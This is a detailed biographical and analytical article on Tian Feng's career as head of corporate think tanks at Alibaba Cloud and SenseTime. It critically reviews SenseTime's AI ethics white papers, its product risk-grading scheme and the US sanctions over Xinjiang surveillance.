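# Tian Feng's career and his role at SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute

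## Tian Feng's background and his work at Alibaba Cloud

Tian Feng (田丰) is a Chinese technology analyst who writes and lectures on cloud computing, artificial intelligence and their business uses. According to his published biographies, he was the founding dean of two corporate research institutes, one at Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, and the other at SenseTime. The SenseTime Intelligence Industry Research Institute (商汤智能产业研究院) is the think tank of SenseTime, an AI company founded in 2014 that first became known for computer vision and face recognition and now also builds large models.

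He has since left SenseTime. In *田丰:马年春节“十亿元红包”,抢夺AI电商新入口!*, 李 and 张 (2026) introduced him in early February 2026 as president of the Fast Think Institute (快思慢想研究院) and former dean of SenseTime's institute. The two reporters, from the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, had asked him about the cash giveaways that China's AI apps were using to attract users around the Spring Festival.

The title "dean" can mislead English readers because the Chinese word, 院长, is the ordinary title for the head of any research institute and doesn't imply a university or faculty. 李 and 张 translate it as "president" for one of Tian's posts and "dean" for the other in the same sentence.

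### What a corporate think tank does

Both institutes are corporate think tanks, which write reports on industry and policy and present their company's views on them. Several big Chinese internet firms have one, including Alibaba Group (AliResearch, 阿里研究院), Tencent (the Tencent Research Institute) and Baidu (a development research centre). Their staff write white papers, often with a consulting firm as co-author, and speak at and moderate conferences. Geopolitechs' *Investment trends and application directions in AI* is a transcript of one such event. Yuan Xiaohui, a senior expert at the Tencent institute, questioned a venture investor and two company founders, starting with how AI agents differ from older tools for automating office software.

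The company pays for this work, and most of the readers are people it wants to persuade, such as customers and officials. Sometimes the research is very close to a sales pitch. Alibaba Cloud and KPMG's *2020消费品生态全链路数智化转型白皮书* (2019), a white paper for makers of consumer goods, opens with a foreword by Zhang Jianfeng (张建锋), then chief technology officer of Alibaba Group and president of its cloud business. Zhang starts from the premise that China's growth is shifting from population and consumption towards technology. Zhang says cloud computing has overtaken traditional corporate IT within ten years on cost, stability, security and efficiency, so a consumer brand should move its systems to a cloud platform and then build its data and AI tools there. The foreword ends by presenting Alibaba Cloud as the supplier that can help. Some of this may well be right, but Zhang doesn't make the case for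 keeping existing systems or hiring a competitor.

Other reports focus on government policy. Deloitte (2024), in a study whose file name marks it as joint work with Alibaba, argues that China should put public cloud first. A public cloud is a set of data centres that many customers rent from one provider, while a private cloud serves a single organisation. Deloitte's main argument is that private clouds waste capacity, using no more than 5% of it, compared with about 40% for public clouds. The United States held 43% of the world's computing capacity in 2023 and China 26%, but public cloud made up 65% of American capacity and only 28% of Chinese. After adjusting for utilisation, Deloitte puts the effective share at 9.54% for the United States and 5.12% for China. It cites the US government as the model, saying that a decade of "public cloud first" policy cut the number of federal data centres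 by about half, or 7,000, and raised the utilisation of some servers from 5% to more than 65%.

The conclusion favours the product Alibaba sells. That doesn't make it wrong, but the last step of the calculation doesn't follow from the earlier ones. American public cloud alone (65% of 43%, at 40% utilisation) comes to about 11% of world capacity, more than the 9.54% Deloitte gives for the whole country. If everything outside the public cloud is private, China comes out below 4%. The corrected figures would strengthen Deloitte's case, since they make the gap about three to one instead of less than two to one.

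A consultancy may also put its name on a report without checking the data. In *中国数字经济互联网之中国特色发展模式*, a joint study with AliResearch and Baidu of how China's internet economy developed, Bain states that it did not independently verify the financial information it used. Such disclaimers are routine in consulting, but the reader still has to rely on companies with a stake in the subject.

Companies often publish this work under their own names, so it can also be hard to tell what the head of the institute wrote, commissioned or merely approved.

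### The speaker biography

The main source for Tian's career is a speaker biography, which the speaker or employer usually supplies. SingCham Shanghai, the Singaporean business chamber in the city, published it in English and Chinese for an event where people from Microsoft, Google, Alibaba Cloud and the Boston Consulting Group also appeared. A conference site of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) has a nearly identical English text, titled *Mr. Feng TIAN*.

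The two hosts' pages count as a single source, because their shared errors point to a common original, probably in Chinese. Both use "meta-universe" for metaverse, and both treat the Ministry of Science and Technology as an example of a "national research group" to which Tian belongs, a garbled translation of a Chinese phrase about research teams on national-level projects. The agreement between the pages is therefore no reason to think that either organiser checked the claims.

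The Chinese text on the SingCham Shanghai page lists several posts and lectureships that the English leaves out. The English paragraph calls him founding dean of both institutes, as if he held the two posts at the same time, but the Chinese puts "former" (原) before the Alibaba one, so Alibaba Cloud came before SenseTime. The biography gives no years, but it lists the metaverse among his specialities, which suggests that someone wrote or updated it in the early 2020s.

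His education is unclear because neither version mentions a degree or university, although five of the six other speakers on the SingCham page list theirs.

It is easy to fill that gap with details about someone else named Tian Feng. Fudan University's staff page *田丰(Felicia F. Tian)* describes a sociologist with a doctorate from Duke whose Chinese name uses the same characters. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *田锋* describes a computer science professor whose name sounds the same and who also works on AI, which makes confusion more likely.

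### The Alibaba Cloud Research Institute

The biography's only claim about his time at Alibaba is that he was founding dean (创始院长) of the Alibaba Cloud Research Institute (阿里云研究院). If this is accurate, he presumably had a large part in setting up the institute. The English text calls it the "Aliyun Research Institute", using Alibaba Cloud's Chinese name.

This institute is easily confused with AliResearch because their Chinese names differ by only one character, 云 ("cloud"). 阿里云研究院 is the think tank of the cloud business, and 阿里研究院 is the think tank of Alibaba Group as a whole. Confusing the two could lead someone to credit Tian with many reports by other people. For example, AliResearch put its name to the study with Bain and Baidu, but nothing connects Tian with that study.

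Alibaba Cloud's 2019 white paper for consumer-goods firms is a fair sample of what the cloud business was publishing at the time, but Tian may not have worked on it. Alibaba Cloud and KPMG hold the copyright, and neither the copyright notice nor Zhang's foreword mentions Tian or the institute. It is also unclear whether he was still at Alibaba Cloud in September 2019, which years he served as dean, what earlier title, if any, he held at Alibaba, and which reports he was responsible for.

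*Alibaba Inside*, a slide deck hosted on a United Nations website, lists its presenter as "Ben Tian, Director, Alibaba Cloud Research Center". This may be Tian Feng, since the surname and employer match and many Chinese professionals use an English first name at international events. But Tian is a common surname, the slides give no Chinese name for the presenter, and no other source links Ben Tian to Tian Feng. It is also unclear whether the "Research Center" is the same body as the "Research Institute". If both the person and the institution match, the deck would be the first evidence for his Alibaba post from outside the speaker biography, and it would suggest that he was also a "director" there. Until someone confirms both matches, the slides can't count as part of his work.

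The biography is therefore the only source for the Alibaba post. The *Global Times* article identifies Tian only by his current institute and his past at SenseTime, even though Alibaba's AI app Qianwen (千问) is one of the main contenders in the story and Tian discusses its strengths. This omission is no reason to doubt that he worked at Alibaba Cloud. A false claim about heading a unit at one of China's best-known companies would be risky to repeat in front of business audiences, and an Alibaba Cloud manager was on the same list of speakers at the SingCham event. Still, an Alibaba document with his name and title on it would be much better evidence.

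### His books

According to the biography, Tian has published 11 books, of which it lists four: *New Infrastructure* (《新基建》), *Cloud Strategy* (《云战略》), *Internet 3.0* (《互联网3.0》) and *Top of Science and Technology* (《科技之巅》). The publishers, years and co-authors of these four are unclear, as is how much of each Tian wrote. The Chinese verb (已出版, "has published") could cover a book he wrote alone or one to which he contributed a chapter. The titles don't help much in identifying the books either. "New infrastructure", for instance, is the Chinese government's phrase for investment in things like 5G networks and data centres, and other authors have used it as a title too.

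Posts & Telecom Press (人民邮电出版社) published a later book, *AI商业进化论* (roughly, "The evolution of AI business"), with Tian as the only listed author. Its subtitle is about "AI+" powering "new quality productive forces". Xi Jinping popularised the second phrase in September 2023, and "AI+" became a government programme in March 2024, so the book probably dates from 2024 or later and may not be among the 11.

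The publisher's blurb appears at the end of *田丰:马斯克未来启示,“十五五”AI新趋势与新动能*, an interview from early 2026 in which Tian answered questions from an unnamed Global 500 company. According to the blurb, the book explains how AI works, sets out four laws of its development and uses first-hand cases to show how AI changes business. The blurb doesn't list the four laws. The book's broad thesis is that AI raises productivity through its use in particular industries. The interview covers similar ground in more detail and gives a better idea of how Tian argues.

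Its most developed argument is about cloud providers, the kind of company he once worked for. Today a customer of a cloud platform picks an AI model and sends it requests. Tian expects that by 2030 the customer will instead give the platform a goal, such as cutting supply-chain costs. The platform will split the goal into tasks, choose the models, tools and data for each, and assemble an agent that delivers the result. Prices would then be based on results, so the fee for a customer-service agent might depend on the rise in customer satisfaction, and the fee for a marketing agent on the rise in orders. Specialists with little programming skill could also tune small models on their private data. His example is a model that screens scans for pancreatic cancer at one hospital.

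He made a similar argument about shopping in his answers to 李 and 张. An AI assistant can recommend products, but it can't complete a sale until it has permission to pay. On this view, the holiday giveaways are meant to get people to link their wallets to an assistant so that later purchases go through easily. He thought Qianwen was well placed because it has both users and Alibaba's merchants. This plausibly explains why companies would give away so much money, but the analysts in the article were unsure whether users would come back once the money was gone.

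Tian's numbers need more caution than his reasoning about business models. He forecasts that by 2030 AI will generate 70% of the video on the internet and consume 10% of the world's electricity, but gives no source for either figure. He also describes a 13:1 gap between demand for high-quality training data and the supply of text, but this is only the ratio of their annual growth rates, which he puts at 200% and 15%. If supply and demand started equal, demand would be about 2.6 times supply after a year and would pass 13 times only in the third year.

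Tian's view of programming was, if anything, too cautious. He described the AI coding tools of early 2026 as mainly completing code, a description that was already out of date, and expected agents to write, test and deploy whole programs by 2030. By December 2026, coding agents could often do work that would take a skilled programmer a full day.

Tian also borrows heavily from others in the interview. Much of his answer on energy and training data relays Elon Musk's views, including that data centres in orbit become the best way to expand AI computing if launch costs fall to $100 a kilogram. He advises companies to connect all their data into one model of the business that clearly defines customers, orders and assets. He credits this method to the American software company Palantir in the Chinese text, but the English version omits the credit.

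## The SenseTime Intelligence Industry Research Institute

Tian was running SenseTime's institute by 2020. *AI可持续发展白皮书* (SenseTime, 2020), a white paper on sustainable AI, lists him as an author and gives his title as dean. It is unclear exactly when he joined the company or when the institute opened, but his speaker biography calls him the founding dean.

In the same white paper, the institute says it aims to become China's leading think tank on the AI industry. It planned to draw on SenseTime's data, technology and commercial projects and to bring in outside experts. Its staff included Liu Zhiyi (刘志毅), a director. By late 2021 they also included Yang Yan (杨燕), who handled strategy and partnerships, and Mao Xiangming (毛翔铭), an assistant researcher.

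It is also unclear to whom Tian reported. The closest evidence is the steering committee for the 2020 white paper, whose six SenseTime executives included the co-founder Yang Fan (杨帆) and the chief marketing officer. They presumably had a say over the text, but Tian did not necessarily report to any of them.

### The institute, the research arm and the ethics committee

SenseTime's technical research arm, 商汤研究院 (SenseTime Research), is easy to confuse with Tian's 商汤智能产业研究院. SenseTime itself seems to have mixed them up in 2020, when it used the research arm's name as the heading for a description of Tian's institute.

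In *平衡发展的AI伦理观*, a report on AI ethics, SenseTime (2021) describes a paper its researchers wrote with Rutgers University about training medical AI without moving patient data out of hospitals. A central model generates synthetic scans, and a model at each hospital compares them with real ones and sends back only feedback. Nothing connects Tian's institute with that paper, but the same report credits the institute with a diagram comparing traditional and smart power grids, which is more typical of a think tank.

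SenseTime's ethics committee, a third body, dates from January 2020 and started with four senior managers and two outside academics. The company's rules reserve at least a third of the seats for outsiders. The committee sets ethics policy and oversees a review process that can reject a proposed product, halt one in development or withdraw one already on sale.

Tian's institute seems to have done some of the analysis for SenseTime's ethics committee. The committee's governance report, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* (2022), credits the institute with most of the diagrams, including the criteria for grading a product's ethical risk. But the reports don't list Tian as a member of the committee, so its decisions about products shouldn't be attributed to him.

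### The 2020 white paper

SenseTime published the 2020 white paper partly as a manifesto for a planned industry alliance called AI Shared Future. Tian shares the author credit with Liu and with Lü Baoliang (吕宝粮) of a research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

The white paper has four principles. The first, on ethics, is that companies should obey local law, respect local customs and use AI only for well-meant purposes. The second is that AI should benefit the public. The third is responsible business, which mostly means handling data properly. A company should tell people what it collects and why, get their consent, offer an alternative to those who refuse and take only what the service needs. The fourth is trustworthy research, which means researchers should be open but withhold what others could misuse. As an example, the authors praise OpenAI for releasing only a reduced version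 of its language model GPT-2. This was already out of date, because OpenAI had released the full model in November 2019.

The authors also match each principle to some of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, but some of the matches are hard to follow. For instance, they list clean water and climate action under the data principle without explaining how data protection would help with either.

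The data principle is the most useful of the four because it's specific enough to check against SenseTime's own projects. The white paper cites face-recognition gates at housing estates in Sichuan, used by several hundred thousand residents, as one example of public benefit. SenseTime says the gates let people in without a card and improve the management of who comes and goes. It doesn't say whether residents who didn't want their faces scanned could keep using a card, as the principle requires. The Chengdu metro project in the 2021 report looks better on this point because passengers choose in an app whether to turn on face recognition.

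SenseTime often mentions that a UN guide to AI strategies, published in June 2021, included the white paper. The listing is real recognition for a company document, but it doesn't mean the UN examined how SenseTime's products work or who uses them.

### "Balanced development" in 2021

SenseTime issued the second report under its own name and dates it to November 2021. Tian is one of six credited authors, with three colleagues from the institute and two outsiders. The chapters are unsigned, so readers can't tell which parts he wrote.

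The report's main idea is an ethics of "balanced development" with three principles. SenseTime says it collected AI ethics policies from around the world and sorted their themes into three groups. This is a reasonable way to learn what governments and companies talk about, but it can't settle what to do when two principles conflict.

**Sustainable development** covers the environment, peace, shared benefits and open cooperation. SenseTime goes further than most environmental policies by calling the right to development the greatest social responsibility and human right. Its main example is China's record of lifting 850 million people out of poverty. (It also dates the UN's Declaration on the Right to Development to 2019, although the General Assembly adopted it in 1986.) If development is the most important right, a company has a strong reason to deploy a useful system even when people object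 to it on other grounds, such as privacy.

**People first** covers human rights, privacy, fairness and help for vulnerable groups. SenseTime's examples include glasses that describe obstacles to people with impaired sight, and software that helps doctors read chest scans. At a hospital in Qingdao, doctors using the software took 20 minutes to issue reports on 120 people returning to work. These are good uses of AI, but they are easy cases because the person whose data the system processes is usually the one who benefits. A camera system that a city buys to watch its residents would be a harder test of the principle.

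**Controllable technology** means that people should control AI and answer for what it does. SenseTime argues that a tool has no will of its own, so responsibility falls on those who develop, use and regulate it. It favours "agile governance", in which companies and regulators let a technology spread while they watch for problems and correct them.

SenseTime defends this approach by analogy with medicine. Chemists first synthesised aspirin in 1897, and it helped a great many people even though nobody understood how it worked until 1971. SenseTime concludes that we shouldn't reject AI just because we can't fully explain it. It thinks we can judge AI by its results instead, and that even people without technical training can do this easily.

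The first half of this is fairly convincing. The second half is weaker, because the harm an AI system does is often hard to see from outside. Someone denied a loan because of a biased model sees only their own rejection and can't compare it with thousands of others. The analogy also barely covers deliberate misuse. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still do harm if its owner uses it to track a minority.

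In the report, "controllable" also means that China should control the core technology itself, and SenseTime treats this meaning as even more important. Such control may be sensible industrial policy, but it doesn't help the people whose faces the system scans. Because of this second meaning, the chapter on controllable technology covers SenseTime's work with Chinese AI chips as well as privacy and testing. By then the company had adapted its software to chips from Cambricon and Hygon and was testing others, including Huawei's.

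The strongest evidence that the ethics process had any effect is SenseTime's claim that it reviewed every new product proposal after the process began and rejected 10% of them. The company doesn't say how many proposals there were or describe any that failed, so the rejections could reflect serious ethical objections or just badly prepared paperwork.

### The 2022 governance report

The ethics committee issued the next report itself, in September 2022. The credited authors are Hu Zhengkun (胡正坤), who headed SenseTime's research on AI ethics and governance, and Tian. The report kept the three principles but moved "people first" ahead of sustainable development.

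The committee proposes AI that is "responsible and assessable" (负责任且可评估). "Assessable" is the new part, and means that a company should be able to show who was responsible for each component, what risks it assessed before launch and what records it kept, so that others can check whether it followed its principles. The committee cites an IBM study in which more than half of the organisations surveyed had endorsed common principles of AI ethics, but fewer than a quarter had put them into practice.

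To close that gap at SenseTime, the committee grades each product by its likely effect on safety, individual rights, fair markets, public security and the environment:

| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| E0 | No machine learning or AI functions |
| E1 | Low risk, with no obvious effect |
| E2 | Medium risk, with an indirect or potentially important effect |
| E3 | High risk, with a direct effect |
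| E4 | Prohibited, because the product breaks the law or SenseTime's principles |

*商汤科技AI伦理与治理*, a later brochure by SenseTime's ethics committee (2025), explains how the grades work. The product team fills in a checklist at the design stage, and the ethics staff assign a grade. The team has to change or drop an E4 product, while E1 to E3 products go through another review before release. Afterwards the ethics staff follow up on all E3 products and some E2 ones.

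This is a big improvement on the general principles of 2020 because it sets out who must do what and when. Its weak point is the definition of E4, because SenseTime decides what its own principles prohibit, and the legal test won't stop a surveillance product where surveillance is legal.

One passage also makes bias sound less serious than it is. The committee complains that users mistake temporary technical problems for lasting ethical ones, such as when a newly installed system recognises people poorly and users call it discrimination. That complaint will sometimes be fair, but if the system works worse for one group than for another, people in that group are treated worse until someone fixes it.

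The report's only detailed case study of ethical design is a robot that plays Chinese chess with children. It reads much like an advertisement, praising the robot's looks and its ability to bring families together. The committee doesn't give the robot's risk grade or describe anything that the ethics review changed. Readers would have learned far more about whether the process works from a case study of a city camera system.

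### The large-model white paper and Tian's letter

The fourth publication, *日日新，思无邪*, covers large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and image generators. The first half of the title is the Chinese name of SenseNova, SenseTime's family of large models. SenseTime's ethics committee (2023) says in the text that the white paper first came out in July 2023, though the online file's address contains the date March 2024. The committee's name is on the cover. Tian's institute produced the paper jointly with the Jiao Tong ethics centre, which he co-directed according to his biography. Hu and Tian are again the authors.

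It opens with a letter to people who work on large models. Tian alone signed the letter, as dean, so it is much better evidence of his own views than anything in the other three publications. He calls for "three-dimensional alignment" (三维对齐), extending a term that AI researchers normally use for making a system do what people want.

1. **Humans and machines.** An AI system should follow its user's intentions and also respect human values, social customs and the law. Tian wants companies to keep looking for bias in their training data and in the ways people use their products. They should then feed what they find into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
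2. **Humans and other humans.** People in different countries should work out a shared set of values for AI that respects their differences in culture and wealth. Tian hoped that the Global Digital Compact, then a UN proposal for common rules on digital technology, would provide the framework. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024.
3. **Humans, technology and the environment.** AI companies should protect the environment and use energy sustainably. He supports this with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that warned of economic and social collapse if growth exceeded the planet's physical limits.

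The second part is the most interesting because the first depends on it. A company can't align a model with human values until it has decided which values to use. Tian accepts that people have always disagreed about them, and he treats this mainly as a reason to seek international agreement. That's a fine long-term goal, but SenseTime was already testing its chatbot with invited users and had to choose some values in the meantime.

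According to the white paper, SenseTime tested the safety of its chatbot, SenseChat, by asking leading questions about "politically sensitive" and "ethically sensitive" topics. The white paper doesn't define either term. For a company operating in China, "politically sensitive" presumably depends a lot on what the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, which is far from a value system shared by all of humanity.

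The numbers in Tian's letter have the same problem as those in his later interviews. He quotes the McKinsey Global Institute as saying that the change AI is helping to bring about is ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution and 300 times its scale, with almost 3,000 times the impact. The last figure looks like the product of the first two, and it's unclear what measuring "impact" this way would mean.

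The rest of the white paper sets out seven principles, covering privacy, false information, copyright, security, transparency, ethics and accountability. It also introduces SenseTrust, a set of tools for testing models, detecting deepfakes and adding hidden watermarks to AI-generated content. SenseTime says that more than ten banks used its deepfake detection. It also says that its models handled risks well compared with the main alternatives, but it shared the detailed results only with selected recipients, citing security. Outsiders therefore cannot check the comparison, even though SenseTime promises "assessable" AI.

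The closing chapter responds to the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. SenseTime doesn't endorse a pause. It says that both AI development and AI regulation should avoid a "runaway race", and asks policymakers to concentrate on problems that have already appeared, such as privacy violations and copyright disputes. This position would suit a company trying to catch up with the leading labs, but many people without a commercial stake also held it at the time. The white paper doesn't really engage with the worry that some risks may be too severe to address only after they appear.

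### The American sanctions

The most obvious objection to this work is that SenseTime was writing its own ethics rules while the US government accused it of helping to violate human rights. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed firms. The department linked SenseTime and several other Chinese companies to the repression and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2021, shortly after the "balanced development" report, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. It alleged that the company had developed face-recognition software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs.

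SenseTime rejected the Treasury's accusations as unfounded. It said they reflected a fundamental misunderstanding of the company, and that it had been caught in the middle of geopolitical tensions. It postponed its stock market listing but completed it in Hong Kong on 30 December 2021.

In defence of SenseTime's ethics publications, companies everywhere write their own AI rules, and an internal committee can stop a bad product long before a regulator hears of it. SenseTime's committee also has outside members, and in January 2025 it passed a pilot certification scheme run by two Chinese government bodies. But none of the four publications answers the allegations about Xinjiang or mentions the sanctions. Describing a government contract that the committee had rejected or restricted would have been a far better reply than another set of principles. The certification doesn't help much either,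 since the allegation is that SenseTime's technology served the Chinese authorities.

The sanctions target the company and don't show that Tian worked on surveillance products. But as a credited author of all four publications, he helped make the public case that SenseTime could be trusted.

### After SenseTime

The 2023 white paper is the last firmly dated publication that calls Tian dean of SenseTime's institute. The undated SingCham Shanghai biography also gives him that title. It can't be earlier than 2022, because it names him as secretary-general of an Asian alliance on technology for sustainable development, which SenseTime and its partners launched that year.

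Tian was at the Fast Think Institute by 31 January 2026, when Tencent News published an interview with him. A few days later, the *Global Times* article called him SenseTime's former dean. He therefore left the SenseTime post between July 2023 and the start of 2026. It is unclear why he left, who succeeded him and who funds his new institute.

Zhang Wang (张望), a SenseTime vice president, was already chair of the ethics committee in 2022 and still held that position in the December 2025 brochure. The brochure doesn't mention Tian.

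## University, government and advisory roles

Tian held many outside titles while he was at SenseTime, according to his speaker biography. Several of the more important ones came from organisations that SenseTime had co-founded, so they are weaker evidence of his standing outside the company than they first appear.

The Chinese version from SingCham Shanghai has more titles than the English:

| Type of role | In both texts | Only in the Chinese |
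| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Co-director of the Jiao Tong ethics centre | Deputy dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute |
| Teaching | Visiting professor at four schools or institutes and an accountancy body | None |
| Government and international | Member of a Ministry of Science and Technology research group, APEC invited expert | UN masterclass lecturer |
| Associations and media | "Core expert" at five organisations, Tencent News observer | Secretary-general of the Tech4SDG alliance, committee member of the China Science Fiction Convention, core expert of a metaverse committee |

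Oddly, the English version omits the deputy deanship and the alliance post, which are among the most senior on the list. The most likely explanation is that it predates the alliance, which SenseTime and its partners launched in 2022. The English text on the CUHK site doesn't mention the alliance either. If the English version is that old, Tian may also have become deputy dean around 2022 or later, but a translator could also have shortened the list.

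The accountancy body's name also differs between the Chinese and English versions. The Chinese name (英国注册会计师协会) includes the word "British", but the English name omits the country and appears just before Singapore Management University, so readers could easily take the body for a Singaporean one. It may be the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), although the Chinese name given isn't ACCA's official one.

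### The Jiao Tong ethics centre

The biography lists Tian as co-director (联席主任) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's research centre for computational law and AI ethics. Computational law covers the use of computing in legal work and the legal questions that algorithms raise. It is unclear when Tian became co-director, who shared the post and how much of his time it took.

The best outside evidence about the centre is a large-model white paper from SenseTime's ethics committee, which credits the centre jointly with Tian's institute. But Tian signed the opening letter only as dean of the SenseTime institute, and both credited authors worked for SenseTime. The university's clearest link to the paper is Ji Weidong (季卫东), a law professor on the editorial board.

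If Tian did co-direct the centre, he helped run both organisations that produced the white paper. The university's name on the cover would then be weak evidence that independent academics had checked SenseTime's claims.

In *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践*, a November 2022 report that Tian co-wrote, SenseTime says it needs outside help with ethics because it is a business, not a specialist research body. It names Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities as its main partners. In the third quarter of 2022, it began projects with universities on data protection in self-driving cars, self-driving laws in the Asia-Pacific region, and the ethics of the metaverse, all topics to which legal scholars could contribute a lot.

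Jiao Tong also has a Center for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Law, which is easy to mistake for the ethics centre. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2020) announced its opening at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Ji directs the center, according to the law school's staff page.

### The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute

The Shanghai city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University set up the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2019. The institute does applied research, helps companies adopt AI and advises government. Its president, Song Haitao, hosted a UN delegation, according to the university's *UN University President and UN Under-Secretary-General Tshilidzi Marwala Visits Shanghai AI Research* (2025).

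SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another research body in the city. In September 2021, CUHK (2021) identified Tang Xiao'ou as the laboratory's director. Tang also founded SenseTime, so the company had ties to both organisations.

SenseTime is one of the research institute's four founders, according to *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, a short profile from the UN Office for South-South Cooperation. The others are Jiao Tong, the government of Shanghai's Minhang District and the state-owned developer Lingang Group. This list doesn't quite match the account in which the city and the university set up the institute. Perhaps the city approved the project and the four organisations built it.

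Tian's title is plausible, since a founding company might well want one of its own managers among the deputy deans. He may therefore have held the post as SenseTime's representative, alongside his main job. Chinese institutes often have several deputy deans (副院长) at once, and their duties range from running a department to attending a few meetings a year.

The post matters more than most of the others because the institute advises policymakers. *Yijing Wang*, a profile of the institute's head of international cooperation published on a UN Industrial Development Organization site, puts the institute's staff at nearly 400 experts. It also credits the institute with more than 40 major policy consultations, more than 50 AI standards, and helping ministries and local governments plan industries. These figures probably come from the institute itself, and it is unclear whether Tian worked on any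 of the consultations or standards.

### Teaching

According to the biography, Tian is a visiting professor (客座教授) at Singapore Management University's business school, the China Europe International Business School (CEIBS) in Shanghai, Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing, Jiao Tong's Qingyuan Research Institute and the accountancy body.

In China this title usually goes to someone with a main job elsewhere who gives occasional lectures. It isn't normally a permanent post, and the holder needn't have a doctorate or publish research. Business schools often invite company managers to speak on short courses for executives, who want to hear how firms use a new technology. Tian's jobs at Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime would make him an obvious choice.

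Viktar Fedaseyeu, another speaker on the SingCham list, is an associate professor of finance at CEIBS, with a doctorate from Boston College and papers in leading finance journals. Tian's title at the same school, by contrast, may refer to a regular course or a single talk.

The title "visiting professor" may not be exact for all five organisations. The Chinese biography lists them together and gives the title once, at the end. Accountancy bodies don't normally appoint professors, so the biographer may have used one title for several kinds of teaching. Course pages from the schools, with dates and subjects, would settle this.

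The Qingyuan title refers to the Qingyuan Research Institute. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026年上海交通大学清源研究院联培基地专业学位硕士研究生招生简章* (2025), an admissions notice for master's students, describes the institute as a joint venture with SenseTime. The institute works on AI for science, large language models, image and other multimodal generation, specialised chips and medical AI. It planned to admit 15 students for 2026. Each has two supervisors, one from the university and one from industry, and moves to the institute for practical work after a first year on campus.

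A programme like this needs people from companies to teach, but it is unclear whether Tian supervised anyone. Qingyuan's research is mostly technical, while he writes about business and policy. His clearest link to the institute is the 2020 white paper on sustainable AI, which SenseTime (2021) says it published jointly with Qingyuan. An invitation to teach there reflects the institute's existing partnership with SenseTime, whereas the business schools had less obvious reasons to invite him.

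### Government and international work

Tian's ministry title in Chinese (科技部等国家级课题组成员) means only that he took part in research teams on national-level projects, including at least one for the Ministry of Science and Technology. The garbled English translation makes it sound grander. A research team of this kind (课题组) usually forms around one project, and its members can be academics or company staff. Membership doesn't make someone an official or a standing adviser.

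The biography doesn't name the project, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the title. In April 2023, for instance, the ministry issued draft rules that would require organisations working in ethically sensitive fields to set up ethics review committees. Helping to write those rules would be real influence on policy, especially for someone whose employer already had such a committee, but supplying a case study for an academic report would count for much less.

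In the November 2022 report, SenseTime says it was applying with several universities for national research projects on the ethics of science and technology. Tian could plausibly have joined a team through one of these applications, but SenseTime doesn't name the projects or the people on them.

APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) is a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. It regularly brings in outside specialists to speak at workshops or contribute to projects, so "invited expert" most likely refers to such work. The biography gives no event or year.

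The UN masterclass is the most promising of the three because a set of slides may come from it. *SenseTime Practice*, a presentation on a UN sustainable development website, names "Ben Tian" as dean of SenseTime's institute. The slides give the same email address as SenseTime's 2022 reports give for Tian Feng, so they are the same person. The file name also includes "Session 33 Tian Feng", but not the name of the event. The slides mention the upcoming Winter Olympics in China, so they date from before February 2022.

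The presenter of the *Alibaba Inside* slides was also named Ben Tian. It would be quite a coincidence if two people with that name had both headed research units at Chinese technology companies and presented to the UN, so the slides are almost certainly his. They support his Alibaba post independently of the speaker biography. "Research Center" is probably another translation of the institute's name.

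In the SenseTime slides, Tian matches the company's work to 12 of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals. Some matches are reasonable, such as AI courses in 35 high schools in Jinzhong, Shanxi province, under the goal of reducing inequality. Others are weak, such as an art exhibition in Shanghai under the goal on health.

The slide on ending poverty is the most awkward. Its example is SenseTime's regional headquarters in Chengdu, whose business included smart cities and covered several provinces and regions, among them Xinjiang. Tian doesn't say what the company did there. Opening a regional office is weak evidence of reducing poverty, and the US government had cited surveillance in Xinjiang when it sanctioned SenseTime.

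Giving this talk would count as international speaking experience, but it wouldn't mean that the UN had endorsed the company's claims or taken Tian's advice.

### The Tech4SDG alliance

Tian's best-documented association role is with Tech4SDG, the Asian alliance for technology to promote the Sustainable Development Goals (亚洲科技促进可持续发展目标联盟). SenseTime started it with Jiao Tong and the Artificial Intelligence International Institute, a think tank in Singapore. The alliance aims to carry out joint research on the ethics of technology and to use technology to meet the UN goals. It resembles AI Shared Future, an alliance SenseTime was planning in 2020, but it is unclear whether one grew out of the other.

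By September 2022 it had more than 40 member organisations in nine Asian countries and regions. According to SenseTime's governance report, the members include well-known universities and think tanks. The report names six of the nine places: mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore, India and Saudi Arabia.

People outside SenseTime confirm that the alliance exists. Ji's Jiao Tong staff page lists Ji as a vice-chair. James Ong, founder of the Singaporean think tank, calls himself a co-founder of the alliance and its Singapore secretary-general in a biography on the SingCham page.

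Ong's biography also makes Tian's title more credible. Ong headed the chamber's innovation and technology group, and the chamber published the two biographies side by side, so Ong would probably have noticed if Tian hadn't been secretary-general. Ong's title leaves it unclear whether Tian was in charge of the whole alliance or mainly its Chinese side.

A secretary-general normally runs an organisation's daily business, so this could have been a substantial job, depending on what the alliance did. SenseTime describes the alliance's aims and size in the two 2022 reports but mentions no finished project, and an alliance can have 40 members without requiring much work from them.

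### Associations and media

The biography calls Tian a "core expert" (核心专家) at five organisations:

- the Internet Society of China, a national industry association
- Outlook think tank (瞭望智库), part of the state news agency Xinhua
- the AI institute of People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper
- China Digital Economy 100 (中国数字经济百人会), a group concerned with the digital economy
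- the Shanghai Association of Artificial Intelligence Technology

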